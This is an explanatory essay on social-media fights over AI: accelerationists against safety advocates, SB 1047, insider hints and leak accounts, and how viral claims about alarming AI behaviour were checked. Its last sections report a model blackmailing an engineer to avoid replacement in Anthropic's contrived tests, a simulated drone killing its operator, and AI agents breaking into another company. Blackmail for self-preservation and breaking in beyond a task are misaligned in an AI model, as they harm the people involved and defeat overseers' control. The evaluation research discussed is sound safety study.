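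The institute's campaigns have since moved in two directions. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. That statement has 134,015 signatures and is much more ambitious than the six-month pause. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns against replacing workers and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a complaint similar to one the "Stochastic Parrots" authors made against the pause letter.

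The contempt has also continued, even though some well-known ethics researchers have moved to other networks. In June 2024 Bender and Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to a Google DeepMind paper on whether language models might deceive people on purpose. They titled the episode *About That 'Dangerous Capabilities' Fanfiction* (2024), and its description accuses big technology companies of using preprints to avoid peer review.

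In May 2026 Bender told the BBC that AI companies' warnings about their own products were "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), from the University of Washington group she belongs to, quotes her as saying that the companies want people to look away from environmental destruction and exploited labour. Her argument about distraction had changed little in three years, but here she aimed it at the companies, which many safety advocates also distrust.

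## Accelerationists against safety advocates, 2022 to 2026

Effective accelerationism began among a handful of engineers who started meeting late at night on Twitter Spaces, the platform's voice chat, early in the Covid pandemic. Many worked at large technology companies, and they used pseudonyms so that they could complain without getting into trouble at work. In May 2022 one of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement, whose name mocks effective altruism. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic history by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis, describes the first replies as a mixture of praise, criticism and bafflement. Timnit Gebru called the founders "absolutely bonkers".

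Jezos thought that years of public criticism had taught engineers to hate themselves, and he wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". That appealed to many people who did not work on AI. Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their profiles, and Andreessen called Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism". Like Andreessen, the man behind the Jezos account had money at stake. He was starting an AI chip company, Extropic, which raised about $14 million, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

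### The argument from thermodynamics

Jezos and a co-founder, "bayeslord", set out their theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). They argue that life copies itself because more copies use up more energy, that intelligence helps living things find energy faster, and that capitalism does the same for whole societies by moving resources to whoever uses them best. They conclude that people should speed this process up and follow the "will of the universe".

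Their case against regulation relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that average fitness rises faster when the members of a population differ more in fitness. Suppose that every firm in one country grows by 3% a year. In another, half the firms don't grow and the other half, the same size at first, grow by 6%. Both economies start growing at 3%, but after ten years the second is growing at about 3.9%, because the fast-growing firms make up more of it. Rules that make firms more alike would remove this advantage. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators can't understand an economy well enough to steer it.

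Critics usually object that a tendency in nature is not a reason to help it along. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Thermodynamics also can't be used to decide how fast to go. Chemists need a separate theory, kinetics, to work out the speed of a reaction, and reactions that release energy too quickly explode.

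Fisher's theorem is a reasonable argument against making all AI companies work the same way, but a poor argument against trying to prevent extinction. Variety helps a population when the failures die out and the successes remain, and an AI that killed everyone would leave no successes.

Jezos and bayeslord also say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligent life need not be human. Opponents took this as indifference to human extinction. Defenders answered that Jezos values consciousness and expects competition to favour conscious machines over unconscious ones. The *Notes* assert this but offer no evidence. Many people who used the label seem to have cared little about this and simply wanted more technology and fewer rules. Bayeslord also insisted that the founders supported work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people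 intend.

### The case that delay costs lives

A more persuasive accelerationist argument, which doesn't rely on physics, is that if AI will cure diseases, people will die waiting for it. Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder", a phrase Fortune (2023) quoted. In Prospect's summary of his position, anyone who slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands.

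As a hypothetical example, if advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by six months would lead to three million deaths. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about 4 in 10,000. Safety advocates think a well-used pause could achieve that. Accelerationists think the danger is negligible, or that a pause would give the lead to less careful developers. The two sides can therefore agree that delay would lead to some deaths and still disagree about whether it would make people safer.

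Using the word "murder" hides that disagreement by assuming that the benefits are certain and the risks are zero. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke writes that he would choose the accelerationists over the "doomers" every time, but he expects AI to cause hundreds of thousands of deaths even if it goes well. He thinks accelerationists put people off by celebrating progress without acknowledging those deaths.

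### Tags, "decels" and memes

Accelerationists put "e/acc" in their profile names, while some supporters of a pause added a pause-button emoji. Studio Dirt quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". The tag appears above every post, so readers know the author's side before they read the argument. Adding one takes seconds and doesn't commit the user to a particular claim. "E/acc" could mean support for nuclear power, opposition to one bill, or a wish for machines to succeed humans and spread across the galaxy.

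Accelerationists also called their opponents "decels", short for "decelerationists", or "safetycels", which echoed "incel" more plainly. Like "doomer", "decel" lumps together people who want very different things. Many safety advocates favour nuclear power, new medicines and most other technology, and want to slow down only one kind of AI research. They don't fit either option when asked whether they are "e/acc or a decel". The word has since spread well beyond safety advocates. In July 2026, 404 Media used it for Donald Trump in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

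The tags occasionally stood for an argument. In a November 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software, more than technologies that help attackers. People in both camps liked the idea, but only readers who knew the essay could tell what the tag meant.

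Accelerationists can reply that a small group without institutions needed memes to be heard at all, and that safety advocates had universities, charities and the heads of AI companies on their side in 2023. But the mockery could also hurt their cause. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist quoted in Fortune (2023), warned that treating so much of society with contempt would turn people against growth.

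### OpenAI's board crisis, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over the weekend, accelerationists on X blamed effective altruists and "doomers". *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday and reposted a thread that told "doomer people" they had wasted their one chance with a "ridiculous stunt". Jezos wrote that effective altruists had always planned to "Infiltrate. Subvert. Co-opt." and advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc. David Sacks, who later attacked Anthropic while working at the White House, wanted founders and investors to replace the board.

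The theory was plausible because two of the four directors who voted to remove Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and a third, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, was leading research on controlling very capable AI. But Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive late on Sunday, wrote on X early on Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Sutskever then posted that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

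Later evidence mostly supports Shear. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for OpenAI's new board and in March 2024 blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI paid for the review and published only a summary, so it might be expected to favour Altman, but his critics gave a similar account. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board and in some cases lied to it. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In testimony for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which became public in November 2025, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to other directors, in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, who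 was not known as a "doomer".

Safety played a part. Toner said Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety procedures, and directors who expect AI to be dangerous have more reason to worry about a chief executive they can't trust. But a board can dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust whatever its members think about the risk of human extinction. On X, people treated Altman's dismissal as a test of two ideologies before they had any evidence of its cause.

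### Forbes identifies "Beff Jezos"

On December 1, 2023, Forbes reported that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. A university laboratory had helped its reporter, Emily Baker-White, by matching Jezos's voice to recordings of Verdon. Verdon reluctantly confirmed it and began promoting Extropic under his own name.

Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, called this doxxing, or publishing someone's private identity or personal details. In Pirate Wires (2023) he argued that a man with 50,000 followers and a very young company had too little power to justify it. Solana also works for a venture capital firm, and he attacks Forbes in the article at least as much as he defends anonymity. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305* is harder to dismiss as partisan, because Scott Alexander, who wrote it, disagrees with Verdon about AI. Alexander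 blocked Baker-White on X and promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year. He also had a personal reason to care, because he had fought to keep his own surname out of The New York Times. Other safety advocates condemned the Forbes article too, and it was one of the few events that winter on which the camps agreed.

Forbes said the identification was in the public interest. It had a reasonable case, since well-known investors were endorsing a movement whose leader was anonymous. Verdon was also arguing for faster AI while building a company that would profit from it, and readers could not weigh that interest without knowing who he was. But Forbes might have reported the conflict of interest without naming him. Verdon said in a podcast summarized by TFTC that pseudonyms are "very crucial" to an efficient marketplace of ideas, because he thinks they let people test opinions that could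 get them fired. Part of the quarrel was over whether to call the identification "doxxing", a word some people reserve for publishing home addresses and phone numbers and others use for any unwanted loss of anonymity.

### Verdon's debate with Connor Leahy

Early in 2024 Verdon debated Connor Leahy, who led the AI safety company Conjecture, for nearly three hours. Machine Learning Street Talk published the recording as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. In its chapter list, the section on existential risk starts at two hours and 32 minutes and lasts about nine minutes. The rest covers topics such as the difference between "is" and "ought", war, and whether anyone should publish designs for F-16 fighter jets.

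Leahy spent much of the debate pushing Verdon's principles to extremes, and Verdon took a long time to concede that some technologies should be banned. On the main point, Leahy compared AI development to rolling dice repeatedly with no plan to stop, so that one roll would eventually be fatal. Verdon agreed that institutions should improve but thought it was far too early for strict controls. Leahy asked how anyone would know when to introduce them.

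This was a real disagreement that could have started a useful debate. Verdon's position makes sense if dangerous AI comes with clear warnings and leaves time to respond, and Leahy's does if it doesn't, or if governments need years to prepare. Neither man said what evidence would change his mind on these questions.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the camps had a specific bill to argue about, SB 1047, by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic risks and take reasonable care to prevent them. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Two claims about the bill spread widely on X.

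Y Combinator claimed in a letter, which many start-ups signed, that California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, could send developers to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. This was wrong. The bill at first required companies to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about misuse would not have qualified. Legislators removed the perjury provision in August 2024, leaving civil penalties.

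The other was that a compulsory "kill switch" would end open-source AI, because nobody can switch off a model that strangers have downloaded. Early drafts were vague enough to cause concern. The final text required a developer to be able to shut down only models and modified versions "controlled by a developer", which excludes copies on other people's computers. Open-source advocates still had a legitimate complaint about liability. Unless someone spent at least $10 million modifying a model, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care against catastrophic uses of the modified version. A company might decide not to release a model openly because of that risk.

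Wiener complained that Andreessen's firm and Y Combinator were spreading falsehoods about the bill. Opponents objected that it would punish developers for other people's crimes and set rules for dangers nobody had observed. They also questioned the motives of Dan Hendrycks, whose organization sponsored the bill, because he had a stake in a company that tests AI for safety. He gave up the stake. Supporters could mislead too, often saying that the bill only held companies to promises they had already made, when it also provided for yearly outside audits and lawsuits by the state's attorney general.

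Musk sided with safety advocates on the bill, although many accelerationists admired him. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on X on August 26, before saying that California should probably pass it. The bill would have burdened his rival OpenAI, which opposed it and which he was suing, but it would probably have covered xAI's largest models too. Legislators passed it that week. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, arguing that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

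### The 2026 residency for video creators

By 2026 safety advocates were trying to reach people who didn't read threads about AI policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they had approached popular science creators, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. That spring Aella, a writer and sex researcher with a large following on X, invited applications for "Plz Don't Kill Us", a free month in Berkeley for people who make short videos. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute partly funded it.

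Andreessen quoted the announcement and called the core of "AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money". Verdon accused "the Doomers" of building "psyop factories" and predicted mass anxiety "more dangerous than the AI products themselves". Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reported that others on the internet called the residency a cult. The application form included a question about sex with a cow, which prompted some of the ridicule.

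The charge about money had some basis. A funded programme for people who post about a cause can make support look more spontaneous than it is, and one participant admitted that this fitted the technical definition of astroturfing. But Andreessen's firm had finished its own eight-week course for content creators a couple of weeks before he complained. The firm also spends tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy, according to *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), which was written for a group that campaigns against the firm's conduct.

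Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes the residency from the inside. Transformer's publisher also trains and funds journalists who cover AI, so it has a stake in such programmes. Nearly 60 people came in July and had to post a video every day on any subject. One of the most popular videos, with more than six million views, debunked exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, which is not what one would expect from a programme meant to spread fear of AI. But the reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one arguing against the idea that AI poses an existential risk, although the organizers said they would welcome it.

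One of those organizers, Ronny Fernandez, said that such a programme becomes an "indoctrination camp" by accident unless its leaders try very hard to prevent it. Safety advocates had been worrying about their own tribalism since at least the winter of the board crisis. On their forums, some feared that fighting accelerationists on X was making their own side less honest, and suggested correcting bad arguments against accelerationists as readily as bad arguments against safety advocates. Others wanted to leave X or ignore e/acc. Critics pointed out that investors were adopting the e/acc label and might never hear a good counterargument if safety advocates stopped responding.

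CJ the X, a video essayist who advised the residency, kept telling the organizers they needed to be "losing control of the narrative", but was "not convinced that they're willing to let go of being right".

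## Hints, leaks and hype from people inside AI companies

Vagueposting means hinting at important news without making a claim that anyone can check. People at AI companies, including chief executives, often do it. On September 14, 2024, Sam Altman posted that the night sky in the Midwest was beautiful and that he was "excited for the winter constellations to rise soon". Digital Trends, following The Verge, pointed out that the dominant winter constellation is Orion, which was also the reported codename of OpenAI's next big model.

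In October Altman dismissed a report that Orion would launch in December as "random fantasy". A spokesperson then said Orion would not come out that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024). In February 2025 Altman confirmed on X that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5 (Fortune, 2025), and OpenAI released the model at the end of that month. The release fitted his hint because February is still winter, but a December launch would have fitted equally well. If no model had appeared by spring, the hint could have been read as a remark about the stars.

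### Why insiders hint

Employees of AI companies can gain followers by posting about being excited, without breaking a confidentiality agreement as they would by announcing a model early. John Herrman wrote in Intelligencer's 2024 article *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* that OpenAI employees had become "micro-celebrities among AI enthusiasts". He argued that their cryptic posts, together with secrecy about real plans, built anticipation that was worth money to a company with sceptical investors. Employees who own shares also benefit from that anticipation. OpenAI seems relaxed about teasers, but it reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to trace real leaks through staff emails and Slack messages, according to The Decoder.

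Séb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, joked about the companies' different styles in a December 2024 post, giving OpenAI's as "big tings coming!!" and Anthropic's as "we are very worried". Language Log's *More AI satire* reproduces the post.

Followers fill in the details that a post's author left out. In August 2026 an OpenAI employee posted about Codex, its coding agent, and readers took the post as a clue to the release date of the Astra model, some of them using numerology. That same week Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and doesn't work for Anthropic, theorized that Anthropic had finished training Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how AI news accounts were repeating his theory with siren emojis about a day later.

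### Leak accounts and their record

Some anonymous accounts present themselves as insiders. The best known, "Jimmy Apples", posted on September 18, 2023 that "AGI has been achieved internally", without saying where. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A week later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote the same sentence on Reddit, then edited his comment to say he was "just memeing" and that nobody would announce AGI in a Reddit comment, DailyAI reported.

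Apples had some credibility by then. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, a newsletter article, credits the account with predicting GPT-4's release date and mentioning an OpenAI project called Gobi months before The Information reported on it. Later that year, Apples suggested that GPT-4.5 might arrive at the end of December, as The Decoder reported in *Rumors say OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 in December*, but OpenAI didn't release it then.

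The anonymous "strawberry" account, which had strawberry emojis in its name, appeared in the summer of 2024, when people were speculating about an OpenAI reasoning project with that codename. On August 7 Altman posted a picture of strawberries from his garden, and a popular rumour account quoted by VentureBeat asked, "What other clues do we need?" Within hours the strawberry account was posting about "Level 2", a step on OpenAI's scale of progress toward AGI, and Altman replied to it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Herrman thinks that reply made an absurd account believable to people already inclined to trust it.

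Marie Haynes, a search-engine consultant, was one of them. She refreshed her feed every few minutes and tested the account's pictures for hidden messages. The account said that GPT-5 would arrive on August 15. When it didn't, she decided that GPT-5 was "Lily Ashwood", a woman who had joined live voice chats on X and whom several listeners took for a machine. Ashwood described herself as a single mother from Massachusetts and made a video poking fun at the theory. Some people treated the video as further evidence. Haynes soon concluded that the whole thing was a grift.

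| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jimmy Apples | The release date of GPT-4 | Reportedly right |
| Jimmy Apples | The existence of Gobi | Reportedly right |
| Jimmy Apples | AGI "achieved internally" by September 2023 | Uncheckable |
| Jimmy Apples | GPT-4.5 possibly at the end of December 2023 | Wrong by 14 months |
| Strawberry | "Tonight, we evolve" | Too vague to score |
| Strawberry | GPT-5 on August 15, 2024 | Wrong by almost a year |

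The two "reportedly right" entries deserve some suspicion. Jorterder (2023), in *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, called Apples a credible insider, but a commenter replied that Apples deleted posts every few months, so the evidence for past successes came from third parties. The commenter also suspected a trick familiar from sports Twitter, presumably posting many predictions and deleting the ones that fail, which makes the poster look like an insider to later readers.

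Still, the strawberry account was posting about a real project, which OpenAI released that September as o1, its first reasoning model. A follower who remembered only that "the strawberry rumours were true" could easily credit the account with information it had picked up from the press.

### The rumours of January 2025

The next wave started with named OpenAI employees. In December 2024, days after the full release of o1, Vahid Kazemi posted that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI". He added that OpenAI had not achieved something "better than any human at any task". Al-Sibai called this caveat fairly massive in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*. That month, OpenAI also announced it was testing a stronger model, o3.

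In January Altman wrote on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he kind of missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

In the week of January 13, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen suggested why OpenAI staff seemed "almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". He wrote that reasoning models can produce data for training better reasoning models, so the company might have "broken out" and be close to automating AI research. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Branwen's theory fuelled the rumour of a secret breakthrough.

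According to Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk on the Alignment Forum, the anonymous accounts "Satoshi" and "Riley Coyote" then began implying that OpenAI had just trained a model whose abilities frightened its own researchers. After the press revealed GPT-4b micro, a specialized OpenAI model for biology, the accounts started saying that the secret breakthrough concerned "health and longevity". Satoshi claimed to be able to leak freely by blackmailing OpenAI's leaders.

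On January 17, Noam Brown, who led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning, complained about "lots of vague AI hype on social media". He wrote that o1 opened a new way to improve models, but that many research problems remained and OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence.

The speculation continued over the weekend, when Axios published a story about "PhD-level" agents. Ruthenis read it as implying that OpenAI had already built them and that Altman would brief Donald Trump, but noted that Axios had a partnership with OpenAI and that the story quoted nobody at the company making that claim. By then the anonymous accounts were talking about superintelligence in "weeks, not years".

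On January 20, 2025, Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month and had not built it, and told people to "chill and cut your expectations 100x!" The full post is in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser, though slowly and with frequent mistakes.

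Ruthenis suspected that OpenAI had orchestrated the rumours, but offered little evidence beyond timing and the company's motive. A simpler explanation is that each group relied on the one before. Staff sounded excited, Gwern proposed a reason, and strangers dramatized it. Readers then took Gwern's theory as confirmation of the strangers' stories, although he had no inside information. Many also misquoted him. As Ruthenis pointed out, Gwern had said that OpenAI's staff might feel close to superintelligence, but people repeated this as a claim that the staff were close.

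Ruthenis found no employee except Brown who had joined in under a real name. McAleer's post shows this isn't quite right, and Altman's blog had raised expectations two weeks before he asked people to lower them. But neither McAleer nor Altman had announced a breakthrough, so they had nothing to retract.

### The Erdős correction, October 2025

A specific claim is much easier to correct. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

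The error came from dropping the word "listed". Bloom replied that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", and GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a direct competitor of OpenAI, wrote "This is embarrassing." According to Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, Weil's post was removed and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. The Decoder was harder on Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, because he had used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" despite knowing what the model had done.

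This all happened over a weekend. Bloom could settle Weil's claim because it specified a number, a list and a result. McAleer's remark about superintelligence had no such details, so nobody could have settled it.

Bloom also said that GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough". Some commentators went further than the correction justified. In *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, published in Bloomberg, Olson (2025) took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Weil was wrong about those ten problems, but it was also a mistake to conclude from his error that AI could not do original mathematics. A false report of a proof is weak evidence about whether a proof is possible, and AI has since proved major open conjectures. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture,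 a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof along with a computer-checked version.

### Forecasts from Musk and Altman

Elon Musk's forecasts are more definite than most hints, but he often revises them. In 2024 he predicted AGI "within two years". In September 2025 he said that Grok 5, xAI's upcoming model, had "a chance" of reaching it. The next month he posted on X that the probability was "10 percent and rising", and an xAI employee replied within the hour, "I trust this forecast of probability." When another user praised the prediction, Musk wrote that Grok 5 "will be AGI or something indistinguishable from AGI". Gabriel Petersson of OpenAI joked that there was now a 10% chance of Musk declaring AGI for a fourth time, and Musk replied, "Pathetic."

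Landymore, in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face*, notes that Musk has defined AGI both as AI "smarter than the smartest human" and as AI that can do anything a human with a computer can do. The two years in Musk's 2024 forecast ran out in 2026. The forecast looks better under the first definition than under the second, because the best models can now prove conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they can't do everything a person with a computer can. The Grok 5 forecast can't be judged yet, because xAI had not released the model as of November 2026. Landymore adds that OpenAI is in a poor position to mock Musk, since Altman had called GPT-5 "generally intelligent".

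In July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The term usually means the point when AI starts improving itself faster than people can follow or control. Around the same time, Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X, in reply to a post about recent advances that mentioned the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the agents had been pursuing a task people gave them.

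The disagreement is partly about what "singularity" means. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the term, expected an unmistakable break. Altman has argued since 2025 for a "gentle" singularity that arrives while daily life still feels normal. Under that definition, almost any new ability counts as confirmation, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove him wrong.

### Hints as warnings

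The best defence of staff hints is that employees see models months before the public does, and some of their hints have been right. In March 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote that the year since GPT-4 would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time to come". The programmer Simon Willison saved the remark on his blog. Many people then thought progress was stalling, but Aschenbrenner's forecast has held up well, as has Brown's sober claim about o1.

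Employees have also had good reasons to be vague. In 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing staff from ever criticizing the company. According to the passage Willison quotes, those who refused to sign could lose shares probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped those terms after the report. Weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer complained in *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that they gave few details. Critics still make that complaint about insiders who resign publicly. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, for example, accused Jacob Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" (Fortune, 2026).

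How much a hint should worry anyone depends on how often staff hint when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose employees post excitedly in 80% of the months when their company has made a major breakthrough, and in 60% of the months when it hasn't. A reader who put the chance of a breakthrough at 10% should raise it to only about 13% after seeing such a post. If staff posted that way in just 5% of ordinary months, the reader should raise it to about 64%. So each empty teaser makes later, sincere warnings less informative, even those from other employees.

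Repetition causes the opposite error, which is roughly what happened in January 2025. If the reader in the first case sees two more accounts pass on the same hint and counts each as new evidence, their estimate rises to about 21%, although they have learned nothing new.

Ruthenis, crediting the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, worries most about the lasting effect of false alarms, which keep a company's admirers enthusiastic but train everyone else to ignore alarming claims, including those of a real whistleblower. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) describes a similar problem with more formal statements, and concludes that the two companies' "hype and doom" made it nearly impossible for policymakers and the public to know what was coming.

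## Viral claims about alarming AI behaviour and what checking found

A claim about what an AI did is usually easier to check than an insider's hint, because it comes from a paper, a transcript or a test report. Most of the alarming claims that spread on X had such a source, but the people who shared them left out a condition that changed its meaning. However, the claim that AI agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company was true, though it sounded as far-fetched as any of the others.

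### Three early cases

In 2017 newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down chatbots after they invented their own language. Researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech had trained the bots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, without rewarding them for using proper English. The bots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else." Kahn (2026) explains in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that the researchers then changed the settings because they wanted bots that could bargain with people. The stories left out this reason, and many implied that Facebook had acted out of fear. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected at the time, but the frightening version persisted. He thinks chatbots have since learned from the coverage and now imitate it.

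Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed in June 2022 that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and posted a conversation with it on Twitter. He had stitched the transcript together from several sessions, and he asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, which assumed the answer. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly will tend to go along with such a question. People who shared LaMDA's most moving replies usually left out the questions. Google said its experts had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support him, and later dismissed him. Google had an interest in saying so, but critics of the company such as Timnit Gebru also rejected his claim. There is no agreed test for sentience, so Google and its critics could only make the much less exciting reply that his evidence was poor.

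In the third case the source itself was wrong. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for getting in the way. The Royal Aeronautical Society published his remarks. When they spread on Twitter on June 1, some users dropped the word "simulated", which made it seem that a real person had died. The Air Force denied running even a simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still thought the outcome plausible. The society added his correction to its article, but people who had seen only a screenshot would not see it.

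### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and Nolan (2025) was titled *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*. Both articles explained that this happened in a fictional test, Nolan's at the top. But someone who saw only the headlines on X could conclude that a real engineer had had an affair and that Claude had threatened to expose it.

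The story came from the system card that Anthropic published with the model. In the test, Claude played an assistant at a fictional company and could read emails implying that it would soon be replaced by another AI and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Even when the emails said that the new AI shared Claude's values and was more capable, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. It did so more often when the emails implied that the new AI had different values.

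In other versions of the test, Claude strongly preferred to plead for its survival by honest means, such as emailing the people who would decide. The testers removed those options to see whether it would do anything worse, so it could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement.

The 84% is therefore the rate of blackmail in a situation that people built to produce it. The rate in ordinary use would also depend on how often such situations arise, which the test didn't measure. If one working session in a million met all the conditions, Claude would attempt blackmail in fewer than one session in a million, or about 8,400 times in ten billion sessions. Someone who uses Claude to edit a letter should be reassured by how rare that is, but a developer would want to run the test because the attempts add up over so many sessions.

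Many posts also treated the behaviour as peculiar to Anthropic. Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers and found similar behaviour across them. The researchers had seen no case of it in real use. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the claim that Claude was only playing along with an obvious story, although what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behaviour.

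Critics thought the tests were too artificial to mean much. One of the study's researchers, Aengus Lynch, wrote that the team had gone through "hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude". The forum answer *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes his post and concludes that the study was "not debunked", but that the blackmail occurred only under very extreme conditions. David Sacks attacked the study on television in 2026, and Fox Business covered his criticism in *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. A member of Anthropic's alignment team gave such critics some support by telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The researcher added that the results had to be visceral enough to affect people who had never thought about the subject (Willison,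 2026).

So Anthropic's staff wanted a memorable story, and they can't have been very surprised that people forgot the details. That is a reason to read the company's summaries carefully, but it doesn't make the result false. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends such tests as a way to find out which situations lead a model to which actions. Even an unlikely situation can show that the model's training doesn't rule an action out. Lynch also reported that the prompts the team developed on Claude worked on every other leading model they tried.

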